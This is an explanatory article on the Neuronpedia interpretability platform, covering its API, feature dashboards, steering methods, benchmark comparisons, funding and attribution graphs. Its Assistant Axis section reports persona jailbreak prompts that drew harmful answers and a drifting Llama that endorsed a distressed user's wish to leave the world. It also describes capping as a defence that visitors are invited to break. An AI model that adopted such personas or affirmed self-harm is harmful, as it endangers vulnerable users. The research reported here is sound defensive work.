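Neuronpedia dates its API to March 2024 and calls it the first for interpretability. At first, the API mainly returned a dashboard's contents as structured data when a user added a few characters to the page's address. It now covers all the site's functions. A program can use it to steer a model or to request a feature's activations on a new text, the most active features in a text, or the most active features for each token. Libraries for Python and TypeScript make these requests easier to write. When Llama 3.3 70B joined the site in late 2025, the API also began to accept batches of up to four prompts, each with at most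 256 tokens.

The API lets users test a label far more thoroughly than they could by hand. Lin had found a feature in Gemma-2-2B that seemed to respond to words beginning with "z". General features like this one often have gaps because of feature absorption, in which a more specific feature, such as one for "zebra", activates in place of the general one. Lin used the API to test all 427 words beginning with "z" on a list of English Scrabble words, and every one activated the feature. This is strong evidence that the feature responds to all such words, but showing that it responds only to them would have required testing a second list of other words. Lin cautioned that the result did not mean absorption was solved.

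### From GPT-2 Small to Gemma Scope 2

Neuronpedia grew mostly because other groups released autoencoders they had trained. In 2024 it added OpenAI's autoencoders for GPT-2 Small and Gemma Scope, a much larger collection from Google DeepMind for the Gemma 2 models. The Gemma Scope autoencoders on Neuronpedia have between 16,384 and 131,072 features each, so visitors can compare a small autoencoder with a large one at the same layer. In late 2025, Neuronpedia added dashboards for three layers of the largest Gemma 2 model, Gemma-2-27B.

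Llama Scope, from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, covers the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. The "future" feature comes from one of its autoencoders, which has about 131,000 features. With one autoencoder of that size for each of the model's 32 layers, the set would have 4.2 million features, about seven times as many as the whole site offered in March 2024.

Gemma Scope 2 is larger still. *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, January 2026) announced dashboards for more than 64 million features from its autoencoders and transcoders. The collection covers the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 at five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind had finished training, but some models still lacked many dashboards and labels, which Neuronpedia expected to complete by mid-February.

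This collection alone is larger than the 50 million features and vectors listed as searchable on the site, so the search probably doesn't include everything in the database. At this size, nearly all visitors rely on labels that no human has checked. A later section covers how accurate these labels are.

### OpenAI's viewer and Transluce's Monitor

Neuronpedia can't run closed models, but the companies that own them can publish stored examples. In June 2024, OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* reported an autoencoder with 16 million features for GPT-4 and came with a public viewer. Visitors could open selected features or a random one and read passages in which each was active. One selected feature responded to phrases about things, especially people, being flawed.

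Willison (2024), in *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4*, quoted a note on the viewer's site that only 65,536 of the autoencoder's features were available, about 0.4 percent of the total. The note added that the passages came from the Pile, not from OpenAI's internal training data. A feature for something common in the internal data but rare in the Pile might therefore have seemed to have no clear meaning. Outsiders could not test such a feature on more suitable text because they did not have GPT-4's weights.

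Some odd features may have had causes other than the sample. Willison found one that seemed to combine God's approval, telling a doctor about prescriptions, and information passed to the Admiralty. OpenAI acknowledged that many features had no clear pattern, and that it had no good way to check interpretations. The features also missed a good deal of what GPT-4 does. Replacing the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction reduced its performance to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. Outsiders can check OpenAI's GPT-2 autoencoders more easily. Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoder for GPT2-Small* lets visitors search them by label or with their own text.

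In October 2024, the non-profit research lab Transluce released Monitor, a website for investigating why a model gave a particular answer. Monitor uses the original neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rather than learned features. Choi, Huang and colleagues produced descriptions for all 458,752 neurons (14,336 in each of 32 layers) in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024).

Because these neurons are gated, Choi and colleagues described the positive and negative directions separately. One neuron's most negative activations came from passages about Pacific Northwest places such as Portland and Puget Sound, while its most positive ones came from text that included "east coast" and "Eastern".

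The method builds on OpenAI's work from 2023. A fine-tuned version of GPT-4o-mini wrote 25 descriptions for each direction of a neuron, based on the passages from chats and web text that activated it most strongly. A second model served as the simulator, and the researchers kept the description with the highest score. In an example with five descriptions of one neuron, the scores ranged from 0.01, for "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", to 0.86, for a list of word fragments containing "ab".

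Choi and colleagues put the cost at about 4.6 cents per neuron, or roughly $21,000 for the whole model. Their descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for descriptions that people had written for a sample of the neurons. The higher score doesn't establish that their descriptions are more accurate, because the researchers chose each one from 25 candidates for how well it suited the scoring model, while the human descriptions went through no such selection.

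Monitor groups the neurons that are active in a conversation by their descriptions, and lets visitors suppress a whole group to see whether the answer changes. In *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, Steinhardt reported using it to study why language models often say that 9.8 is smaller than 9.11. A commenter on *Introducing Transluce* described a similar case, in which Llama answered that there were no r's in "berry". Monitor showed a group of active neurons related to currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. After the commenter suppressed them, Llama correctly counted two. The explanation is plausible, but the commenter did not report whether suppressing an unrelated group would also have changed the answer.

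## Steering a model in the browser, from 2024

Neuronpedia's steering page lets visitors strengthen or suppress features, much as Transluce's Monitor lets them suppress neurons. The visitor picks a model, searches for a feature by its label, sets its strength with a slider and sends a message. The page then shows the default and steered models' replies side by side. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token, so any difference between the replies should come from the steering.

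### What the slider does

By default, according to Neuronpedia's *Steering*, the server adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activations while it writes:

h′ = h + αd

Here h is the residual stream vector at one token in the feature's layer, d is the feature's direction, and α is the strength. The later layers receive h′ instead of h. The server repeats the addition at each token, and a checkbox extends it to special tokens, such as the marker that opens a user's turn. The weights stay the same, so the model returns to normal as soon as the additions stop.

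A second setting multiplies the strength of every chosen feature. The site's sample API request uses a strength of 38.5 and a multiplier of 4 for a feature in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, so α is 154. The API accepts up to 240 steering requests an hour. Visitors can also upload their own directions, and each one gets a dashboard like a feature's. Neuronpedia later added steering to its attribution graphs, and its Jacobian lens lets visitors swap one concept for another.

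A negative α subtracts the direction, but this can overshoot. If the feature was inactive on a token, subtracting a fixed amount pushes the vector the opposite way. Neuronpedia's "Orthogonal Decomp" method avoids this by splitting h into a part along d and a part perpendicular to it, then multiplying only the first part by the strength. A strength of 0 removes the direction exactly, and a strength of 1 changes nothing.

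Clamping sets the feature to a fixed value c wherever the model runs. Anthropic's researchers used it in the paper behind their Golden Gate Bridge demonstration. The autoencoder first encodes h, which gives the feature's current activation f. The software changes f to c, decodes the result, and adds back whatever part of h the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. Since the decoder only adds up directions, all of this amounts to

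h′ = h + (c − f)d

With c = 10, a token where the feature is already at 6 receives 4 units of d, and a token where the feature is inactive receives 10. Simple addition would give both tokens the same amount.

Capping changes h only when it goes past a limit. In the version that Neuronpedia hosts for the Assistant Axis, described below, the limit τ is a minimum:

h′ = h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

The direction v has length 1, so h · v measures how far h extends along it. If τ is 5 and h · v is 3, the formula adds 2 units of v, which raises h · v to 5. If h · v is 8, the formula changes nothing, so capping does not affect a model while it behaves normally.

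### Why strong steering breaks the text

A simplified calculation, which ignores the later layers and the rescaling between them, shows how much steering can change a model's predictions. If each unit of d raises the score of "cat" by 0.30 and the score of "dog" by 0.05, then at α = 10 "cat" gains 3.0 and "dog" gains 0.5. A model's probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of its scores, so the odds of "cat" over "dog" grow by a factor of e^2.5, or about 12. If "cat" was a quarter as likely as "dog" before steering, it becomes about three times as likely.

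At α = 40 the factor is e^10, or about 22,000. The words that d favours become more likely than all others, including the articles and verbs that a sentence needs. Each repeated word also becomes part of the text the model is continuing, which makes further repetition more likely.

Steering does further damage because layers usually rescale the vector they read to a standard length. If αd is three times as long as h and at right angles to it, rescaling shrinks h's part of the vector to about 32 percent of the length it would have without steering, so the later layers receive a much weaker version of what the model had computed from the text.

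*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives an example from layer 22 of a Gemma 2 model, using a feature that promotes forms of the word "hair". At low steering strength, the model continued "She saw a" with a woman dressed in black, as it would have without steering. At the best strength, it wrote about a girl whose hair was a mess, and at high strength it repeated "hair" over and over. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, a theoretical analysis, also describes how too little strength has no effect and too much ruins the model's performance.

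### Golden Gate Claude

The best-known demonstration of steering came from Anthropic in May 2024. Its researchers had just published a paper on millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one that responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. They turned this feature up and let the public talk to the modified model for 24 hours.

Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* gives typical examples of the model's answers. When asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. When Willison asked for pet pelican names, its first suggestion was "Golden Gate". It also gave him a recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels that included wiping away any fog and pouring the chocolate over the bridge.

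Anthropic said it had neither told the model to pretend nor trained it further, and called the change precise and "surgical". That describes the intervention better than its effect, since the model mentioned the bridge in its answers to most questions. The public could try only the one feature Anthropic had chosen. Neuronpedia compares its steering page to this demonstration, but its visitors can choose any feature on the site whose model is available for live inference.

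### Goodfire's hosted steering

Goodfire, an interpretability company, offered steering as a commercial service. In late 2024 it trained an autoencoder on Llama 3.3 70B and gave the public access through an API and a playground. The company argued in *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* that changing a model's internals could be significantly more powerful than "black box" methods alone. One function, AutoSteer, automatically chose which features to adjust and by how much to produce a behaviour the user wanted.

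Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* includes a test in which the model described the Andromeda Galaxy while a feature made it talk like a pirate. A few pirate expressions appeared at a strength of 0.4, and the style changed completely at about 0.5. At 0.6 most of the facts were still right, apart from the galaxy's size. At 1 many were wrong, and some measurements were in nautical units such as knots. At 1.4 every factual claim was wrong. The language model that rated the answers still gave high scores because Goodfire had asked it about coherence and pirate speech but not accuracy. A visitor who only looks for the intended effect can also miss factual errors.

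Goodfire also removed features it considered harmful. Together with features that were never active, these made up about 30 percent of its autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.5 percent of the one for Llama 3.3 70B. Safety researchers could ask for the full versions.

In January 2025, Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* released both autoencoders for download. Since February 2026, Goodfire's pages have carried a notice that its demo interface and API are deprecated. Neuronpedia had already enabled steering with the larger autoencoder on November 22, 2025, but users who had built on Goodfire's API would still have had to rewrite their programs.

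### The Assistant Axis

In January 2026, Neuronpedia and Anthropic launched a demonstration that uses steering to keep a model's behaviour steady. Visitors can compare the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B with a version whose activations are capped along one direction, in prepared conversations or their own. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) calculates that direction from the difference between the model's usual character and many other characters, rather than taking it from an autoencoder.

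Researchers had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost. For each role, each model answered 240 questions under five different instructions, which gave 1,200 answers. Another language model discarded the answers that didn't express the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over the rest to get a vector for the role. To get the Assistant Axis, they subtracted the average of the role vectors from the average activations for the model's default character, the helpful Assistant.

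They also looked for the direction along which the roles differed most, without using any information about which character was the Assistant. In all three models, this direction ran from fantastical characters to evaluators and consultants, and it was close to the Assistant Axis. This is good evidence that the axis reflects something important in the models and is not just a product of how the researchers defined it.

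To study drift, the researchers had other language models play the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models being studied stayed close to the Assistant in conversations about coding and writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. In one conversation, Llama's replies endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. When the researchers replayed the user's messages with capping, Llama's replies identified signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people.

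The larger test used 1,100 prompts that tell a model to adopt a character likely to comply with harmful requests. These prompts produced harmful answers 65 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 percent for the same kinds of request without a character. Capping reduced the rate by nearly 60 percent in Qwen and Llama without lowering scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The best setting for Llama capped 16 of its 80 layers, from 56 to 71.

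Those figures are for the best of many settings, which the researchers chose using these same tests, so the results may be somewhat worse on new prompts. After a 60 percent cut, a model that had given harmful answers 65 percent of the time would still give them 26 percent of the time. Chanin and colleagues acknowledged that the capped model could be broken and invited visitors to try. The drift study used simulated users, and none of the three models was at the frontier.

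### AxBench and the replies to it

Demonstrations show steering at its best, but in *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured how well it works on average and compared it with prompting the model. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B, from Neuronpedia's labels for the Gemma Scope autoencoders. For each concept, the steered model answered ten ordinary instructions at 14 steering strengths. They used five of the instructions to choose the best strength and the other five to test it.

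A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three questions: whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

The overall score is 0 if any of the three ratings is 0. In a later study that used the same scoring, a model steered towards alcohol correctly translated "good evening" into French, then added a reminder to drink responsibly. Its ratings of 2, 2 and 1 gave a score of 1.5. A model steered towards China was asked what to see in Montgomery, Alabama, and described Beijing, which scored 0 because it ignored the instruction. Some of Golden Gate Claude's most entertaining answers might have scored 0 for the same reason.

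In AxBench, prompting averaged 0.894, and LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, averaged 0.615. Adding the difference between average activations on texts with and without the concept scored 0.239, and steering with autoencoder features scored 0.165. The lowest possible score above 0 for an answer is 1, so more than four in five answers steered with features must have scored 0.

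Wu and colleagues accepted that the autoencoders' poor performance partly reflected the limits of automatic labelling. If a feature's label is wrong, steering with it will push the model towards something else, and the rating for the labelled concept will be low. They also tried choosing, for each concept, the feature whose activations best distinguished texts that contained it. Features chosen this way were much better at detecting concepts, but the steering score fell slightly, to 0.157.

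Arad and colleagues offered an explanation. Some features mainly respond to something in the input, while others mainly affect the output, and few do both strongly. They calculated an output score for each feature by amplifying it on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and checking how likely the tokens it should promote became. In Gemma 2, features that respond to the input were common in the early layers, and features that affect the output were common in the later ones. Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench test for Gemma-2-9B using only features with high output scores:

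| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (Wu and colleagues) | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA (Wu and colleagues) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference in averages (Wu and colleagues) | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Features (Wu and colleagues) | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Features, unfiltered (Arad and colleagues) | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Features, output score of at least 0.1 (Arad and colleagues) | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The filtered features scored roughly three times as high as those in AxBench. The filter accounts for only part of that gain, because Arad and colleagues' unfiltered features also scored higher than AxBench's. Filtering raised their scores by a factor of 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31. It also drops the concepts whose features steer badly, while the scores for prompting and LoRA cover all the concepts.

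*Steering LLMs?* (2026) also replaced the labels. Jørgensen and Hansen used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, whose users tag their questions with subjects such as "baseball". For each feature, they measured how well the share of tokens on which it was active predicted each tag. They dropped rare tags and features with very low output scores, then kept the 50 best pairs of feature and tag. When they clamped the features and used a separate strength for each pair, features from several forums matched AxBench's LoRA score on Gemma-2-9B.

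The paper's subtitle is that autoencoders "*can* outperform simple baselines", and they did beat some, but prompting still worked better. Jørgensen and Hansen compared their 50 best pairs with 100 random Neuronpedia features, which gave their pairs an advantage. The selected features steered better than the random ones even with their original Neuronpedia labels, so the new labels can't explain the whole improvement. The method also didn't steer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct well. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering a form of controlled damage, more useful for research than for products.

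Asking is still the better way to get a model to talk about dinosaurs. The slider is mainly useful for experimenting on the feature.

### What steering says about a label

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that successful steering can confirm a label as the "ground truth", because steering is a causal experiment and doesn't depend on one collection of texts. Their argument holds for the feature's effect. In their tests, raising a feature labelled "dinosaur" made a model suggest dinosaur names for an unrelated YouTube channel. This shows that the feature can push the output towards dinosaurs, which a list of top passages could not show.

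However, most labels on Neuronpedia are meant to describe when a feature is active, and steering doesn't test this. Steering with the "hair" feature worked well, but none of the tokens that activated it most strongly were among the words it promotes. It may be active just before "hair" is likely to appear. Someone who used it to search for texts that mention hair could therefore find the wrong ones, even though the steering demonstration worked perfectly.

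A failed steering demonstration is equally weak evidence against a label. Arad and colleagues tested a layer 8 feature that activates strongly on the word "primary". Steering at medium strength had no useful effect, and at high strength the model repeated "school", as if every previous word had been "primary". The label "primary" would accurately describe the feature's activations, even though the feature isn't useful for making the model write about primary things.

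Steering also provides little evidence of how broad a label should be. Answers full of dinosaurs are compatible with "dinosaur", "prehistoric animals" and "*Jurassic Park*". In another example from Jørgensen and Hansen, a feature they had labelled "equipment" made the model give advice about shoes, which suggests a narrower label. The automatic ratings can also mislead. A feature labelled with a misspelling of "ornithology" made the model describe Walt Disney as a bird who grew up among finches and sparrows, but the judge scored it 0 on whether it included the concept.

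The slider can also activate a feature at strengths and on tokens where it would never occur naturally, so the result may not reflect what the feature does in ordinary use. Other directions may also have the same effect. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that features pointing in nearly the same direction as a trained detector for a behaviour tend to steer about equally well. A visitor can guard against some of these errors by trying the feature at a strength close to its highest recorded activation and by repeating the test with an unrelated feature. To check whether the label correctly describes when the feature is active, the visitor still needs the dashboard's test box.

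## Funding, control and the open-source release of 2025

Neuronpedia's test box and steering page are free to use, so donors have to cover the cost of the GPUs that run them. Neuronpedia doesn't seem to have published financial accounts, but grant pages and funders' lists show where some of the money came from.

### Grants since 2023

The first grant, $2,500 in July 2023, came from Manifund, a funding platform that gives individuals budgets to hand out. Austin Chen, who awarded it, explained in the comments on Manifund's *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders* that he was paying Lin after the fact for a working demo. He estimated that three or four weeks of engineering of that quality would normally cost $10,000 to $20,000. Chen admired the website but had little sense of whether it would be useful for AI safety.

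Lin also had a $25,000 grant that summer, from a funder that one commenter called "EV". This was probably the three-month grant that supported the labelling game, which came from an effective altruism fund. Lin paid some of the bills himself in 2023, and by February 9, 2024 the grants had run out and he was paying for everything.

He then asked donors for $250,000 to cover one year. His budget included $90,000 for taxes, $5,000 to $7,000 a month for living costs, about $3,000 a month for contractors and other help, and $3,000 to $5,000 a month for servers and databases. Supporting one engineer would have taken 60 to 70 percent of the money, and running the site at most a quarter. Servers were cheap at the time because the site hosted only GPT-2 Small, which can run without a GPU, but Lin warned that larger models would get expensive very quickly. He was working more than 70 hours a week and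 doing all the programming, design and support himself.

The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks from advanced AI and other possible catastrophes, then funded Neuronpedia for a year. Lin and Bloom announced this in March 2024 without giving the amount. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* lists three later donors: OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Manifund wrote the piece to raise money and presented Neuronpedia as one of its successes, but Lin also thanked AISTOF, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and OpenAI's Superalignment team in March 2025.

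Only the Survival and Flourishing Fund seems to have published the size of a large grant. Its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) includes $133,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, for Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia. A panel of recommenders estimates how valuable each further amount of money would be to each applicant. Tallinn rates the recommenders in a similar way, and software turns all these estimates into grants, which he can adjust. Six recommenders on the main track gave Decode $86,000, and a simulated recommender that averaged everyone's estimates gave the other $47,000. Two smaller panels, for projects on fairness and freedom, gave Decode nothing.

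The grant was about 0.7 percent of the $19 million that the fund recommended in that round. Decode is not on the list in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), a round in which the fund recommended $34.33 million. The fund says the list covers most of its recommendations, but the list doesn't show whether Decode applied.

Other funders must have given considerably more. In a grant application, apparently from late 2024, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom reported that projects associated with Bloom had received more than $500,000 in 12 months through Decode Research and Neuronpedia. A well-funded university group might get a similar amount. Longterm Wiki, which compiles funding records, lists a two-year grant of $1,095,017, or about $548,000 a year, for David Bau's work on interpreting language models at Northeastern University.

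That grant came from Open Philanthropy, which is now called Coefficient Giving. In November 2026, Neuronpedia's home page still used the old name in its list of supporters, which also included Decode Research, the Long-Term Future Fund, AISTOF, Anthropic and Manifund. Lin did not mention Open Philanthropy or Anthropic in his acknowledgements of March 2025, so their support may have begun later. No public grant page appears to show what Open Philanthropy, Anthropic or AISTOF gave. Anthropic may have given staff time or computing credits rather than money.

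### Decode Research, SAELens and Ashgro

Lin, Bloom and Curt Tigges worked on Neuronpedia as Decode Research. Its donation page, *Decode*, gives the project's full name as "Decode: Neuronpedia, SAELens, and more". SAELens is a free software library for training, loading and studying sparse autoencoders. A separate $25,000 Manifund grant, also from July 2023, helped Bloom release it.

SAELens and Neuronpedia share a catalogue of autoencoders. Each entry in SAELens lists the model's name, the download location and the address of the dashboards on Neuronpedia. Neuronpedia's inference servers use the same entries to load autoencoders. A researcher who finds an interesting feature on the site can therefore load the autoencoder it came from and run larger experiments elsewhere. The arrangement also favours autoencoders in SAELens's format. As of April 2026, the developers had not yet written instructions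 for loading any others.

Donations to Decode go through its fiscal host, a charity called Ashgro. A fiscal host accepts donations for projects that are not charities themselves and usually handles their accounts and legal paperwork. This arrangement spares a small team the work of setting up a charity, but the team may then have no board of its own. Decode does not appear to have published the names of any board members. Ashgro also received the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 grants for two other AI safety groups, Apart Research and Timaeus.

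### The release of March 2025

Lin released Neuronpedia as open source on March 31, 2025, after the team had put most new site features on hold for two months to tidy and document the code. The code has an MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell it as long as they keep the copyright notice. Lin also made all the site's public data available for download. The data covered 11 models and more than 60 million features, with over 50 million labels and three billion activations, or about 50 stored activations per feature.

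Lin's main reason for the open-source release was that collaborations took up too much of his team's time. To host data from AxBench, for example, the team had built a way to explore and search concepts as an alternative to autoencoder features. Each such project meant writing new software and checking it with the researchers. Under an open licence, researchers could write the parts specific to their work, and Lin's team could handle the interface and scaling.

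Outside programmers did start to contribute. One of them, zazer0, added an option that lets a local copy of Neuronpedia reuse models already on the computer, and the official instructions now recommend it. The open licence had moved some of the work from writing code to reviewing it, and the same few people did the reviewing. Less than three months after the release, Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, apologised for a review backlog.

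The release also lets a group that invents a new kind of autoencoder share its data. The group exports its activations, labels and metadata, and after Lin's team adds the files to the public collection, other people can import them into their own copies.

### Running a copy

Ecosyste.ms' *hijohnnylin/neuronpedia* reproduces the instructions for running a copy as they stood in April 2026. The user builds the website on a computer, preferably one with at least 16 gigabytes of memory, and starts with an empty database. An administration page then downloads the data for one autoencoder at a time, which can take up to an hour even for GPT-2 Small. The developers call this page "finicky", and it can't resume an interrupted download or check that the data are complete. Downloading the whole four-terabyte collection at 100 megabits per second would alone take about three and a half days.

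Once the data are in place, the dashboards work without a GPU. The label search requires an OpenAI account, because an OpenAI model turns each query into a vector. Vectors from different models aren't comparable, so switching to a free model would mean recomputing the vectors for all the labels.

Steering and testing require running the language model itself. GPT-2 Small will run on a laptop, though the local setup supports only one model at a time. Larger models need rented GPUs. Clarke and colleagues budgeted $1.19 an hour for an A100, a GPU common in data centres. At that price, one A100 running all year costs about $10,400. Llama 3.3 70B takes up about 140 gigabytes in the usual 16-bit format, so it needs at least two 80-gigabyte GPUs, which would cost roughly $20,800 a year at the same rate. The public site lists 42 other models, although most are much smaller.

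If Neuronpedia closed, someone else could host a copy of its dashboards at a new web address. Links to the dashboards in published papers would still stop working unless the new host also took over the old address.

By April 2026, users of GitHub, which hosts the code, had made 98 forks (copies they can change). Making a fork is free and takes a few clicks, so this number doesn't show how many people run a working copy. Most forks probably have a narrower practical use than replacing the public site. For example, a laboratory can load private autoencoders into its own copy and keep the results to itself.

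### Who decides what appears

Lin and his colleagues seem to make these decisions for the public site. In 2024 the team used its submission form partly to see which kinds of autoencoder were in demand and how much work they would take. In 2026 the last step, adding the finished dashboards to the public collection, still required an email to Lin. The team appears to have published no criteria for accepting or rejecting a release.

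The team also chooses what visitors see first. In November 2026 the home page marked nine of the site's 37 releases "Featured". Three were from Anthropic, two from its fellowship programme, two from Google DeepMind, one from Fudan University and one from Adam Karvonen and Can Rager. Similarly, when attribution graphs arrived in 2025, the menus showed examples from Anthropic's paper and from software by two Anthropic Fellows. Users could ask by email or Slack to have their own graphs added to the menus.

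Rate limits matter more to researchers who use the API. The default of 240 steering requests an hour is enough for someone trying out a few features, but the 70,000 answers that AxBench needed for each layer would take about 12 days. Since June 2025, researchers have been able to email the team to ask for a higher limit, which it grants free for a set period. Lin had approved a few researchers when he announced the scheme, but he gave no rules for who qualifies. Researchers with their own GPUs can run the same software without any limit, which reduces the risk of unfair treatment.

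It is less clear who can correct or remove a page. Users can vote, comment and add competing labels, but none of these deletes a wrong label. They can also report the problem on GitHub, where the project had 72 open issues in April 2026. The project appears to have no public procedure for correcting or withdrawing a release, no way to appeal, and no policy on conflicts of interest. Even if the team corrects a label, copies already downloaded will keep the old one.

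### A small team close to the laboratories

An informal system can work well while the people running it are careful and available, but Neuronpedia has depended on very few people. Bloom left and now leads work on model transparency at the UK's AI Security Institute. Tigges has left too, which Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team and makes grants through Manifund, regretted on Manifund's *Support for SAELens and other Decode Research Projects*. He called Lin an outstanding engineer but described Tigges as the main person at Decode with a research background.

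Nanda asked David Chanin, who had worked on feature absorption, to apply for money to help fill the gap. Manifund's *Neel Nanda* page lists $6,800 donated for this. The small grant had visible results, since Chanin is now credited with five of the site's releases and co-wrote its January 2026 newsletter. Much still depends on Lin, though. The code is in his personal GitHub account, and reports of security problems go to his email address.

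Nanda's two roles also show how close the site is to the laboratories whose work it presents. He encouraged Decode to apply for another grant to pay for the computing for 40 million dashboards and their labels for Gemma Scope, his own employer's collection of autoencoders. Decode had already produced about a fifth of the dashboards. On Manifund's *Decode Research compute for generating dashboards* page, Nanda said he expected to pay for at least part of the rest, but his public list of donations has no entry under that title.

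The first version of the application contained little detail, and Chen asked for more. Lin replied that he had been worried about revealing something Google DeepMind wanted to keep private. He then decided that secrecy was unnecessary because Gemma Scope was already public, and added the details. Though minor, the episode shows that Lin considered a laboratory's wishes when deciding what to tell his funders.

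Working with the laboratories also has clear benefits. Lin (2025) reports in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* that Anthropic's researchers spent a good deal of time helping other groups implement attribution graphs correctly. Decode then published a joint study with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire and EleutherAI. Four teams divided the work of building and testing eleven types of transcoder, which would have been slow for any of them alone.

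There is no public evidence that a laboratory has had an unwelcome result removed from Neuronpedia. The site hosts AxBench, whose full title includes the claim that simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders, the method behind most of the site's dashboards. It also hosts work from Alibaba, Stanford, Apollo Research and several individuals. Uneven promotion is a more likely problem than removal. Anthropic's methods have often received specially built tools and a prominent place on the home page, while AxBench appears far down the list without a "Featured" mark. The mark shows only that Neuronpedia chose to promote a method, though a visitor could easily conclude that the featured methods are the best tested.

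Company-run services would be harder for outsiders to restore than Neuronpedia. Nobody outside Anthropic could bring back Golden Gate Claude without the model's weights, and Goodfire could deprecate its steering API at any time. Neuronpedia could also disappear, but since its open-source release in 2025, another group could restore most of it from the code and exported data if it could pay for the servers. Goodfire's downloadable autoencoder for Llama 3.3 70B, which Neuronpedia now hosts, has already survived in a similar way.

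## Attribution graphs in the browser, from 2025

Attribution graphs try to show which features a model used on a particular prompt and how those features acted on one another. Dashboards and steering don't reveal this, because a dashboard describes one feature and steering shows what happens when someone changes it. Anthropic published the method in two papers on March 27, 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build the graphs, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, the company's lightweight production model.

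Readers could explore the graphs Anthropic had published, but they couldn't make new ones for Claude because its weights are private. On May 29, Anthropic released circuit-tracer, a free library that makes the graphs for open models, and Neuronpedia opened a viewer that runs the library for visitors. Visitors type a prompt and get a graph within seconds. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) credits the library to Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, who were Anthropic Fellows, and the Neuronpedia viewer to Decode Research.

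Users made almost 5,000 graphs in the first 15 days, about 330 a day, according to Lin's June 13 count. The total had passed 7,000 by early August, according to Neuronpedia, so the pace had dropped to roughly 40 a day.

### From a prompt to a graph

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) demonstrate the *circuit-tracer* library with the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Gemma-2-2B completes with "Austin". The library runs the model on the prompt and records its activations. It then builds a stand-in for the model that replaces the MLP layers with transcoders, so the computation passes through features instead of neurons.

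Neuronpedia began with the per-layer transcoders from Gemma Scope, each of which approximates one MLP layer. Anthropic's papers used cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

A transcoder is not accurate enough to stand in for the MLPs by itself. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer research model with their largest cross-layer transcoder, which has 10 million features, the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts. The test excluded tokens that the model had predicted very confidently. The software therefore calculates the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's version at every token, and adds it back as an error node.

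Error nodes make the stand-in's output match the model's exactly on that prompt. Because they guarantee the match, it is not evidence that the graph describes the model's real steps. Error nodes also can't be interpreted and have no incoming edges, so a path traced back to one ends there. In an extreme case from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude refused a scrambled-letter request for malware. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace the source of the refusal.

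Two other parts of the model complicate the arithmetic. Attention patterns determine how much each token takes from earlier tokens, and normalisation rescales the vectors that layers read. Both depend on many activations at once, which makes it hard to give each feature a separate share of the result. The software freezes the attention patterns and the rescaling factors at their values from the first run. One feature's effect on the input of another is then linear:

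A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the activation of the source feature s, and w(s→t) is how much one unit of it adds to the input of the target feature t. The product A is the edge in the graph. For a per-layer transcoder, the second factor is

w(s→t) = d(s) · J e(t)

The vector d(s) is the direction the source writes to the residual stream, and e(t) is the direction the target's encoder reads. The matrix J adds up all the routes between them, along the residual stream and through the frozen attention heads. A cross-layer feature writes at several layers, so the software adds the results for those layers.

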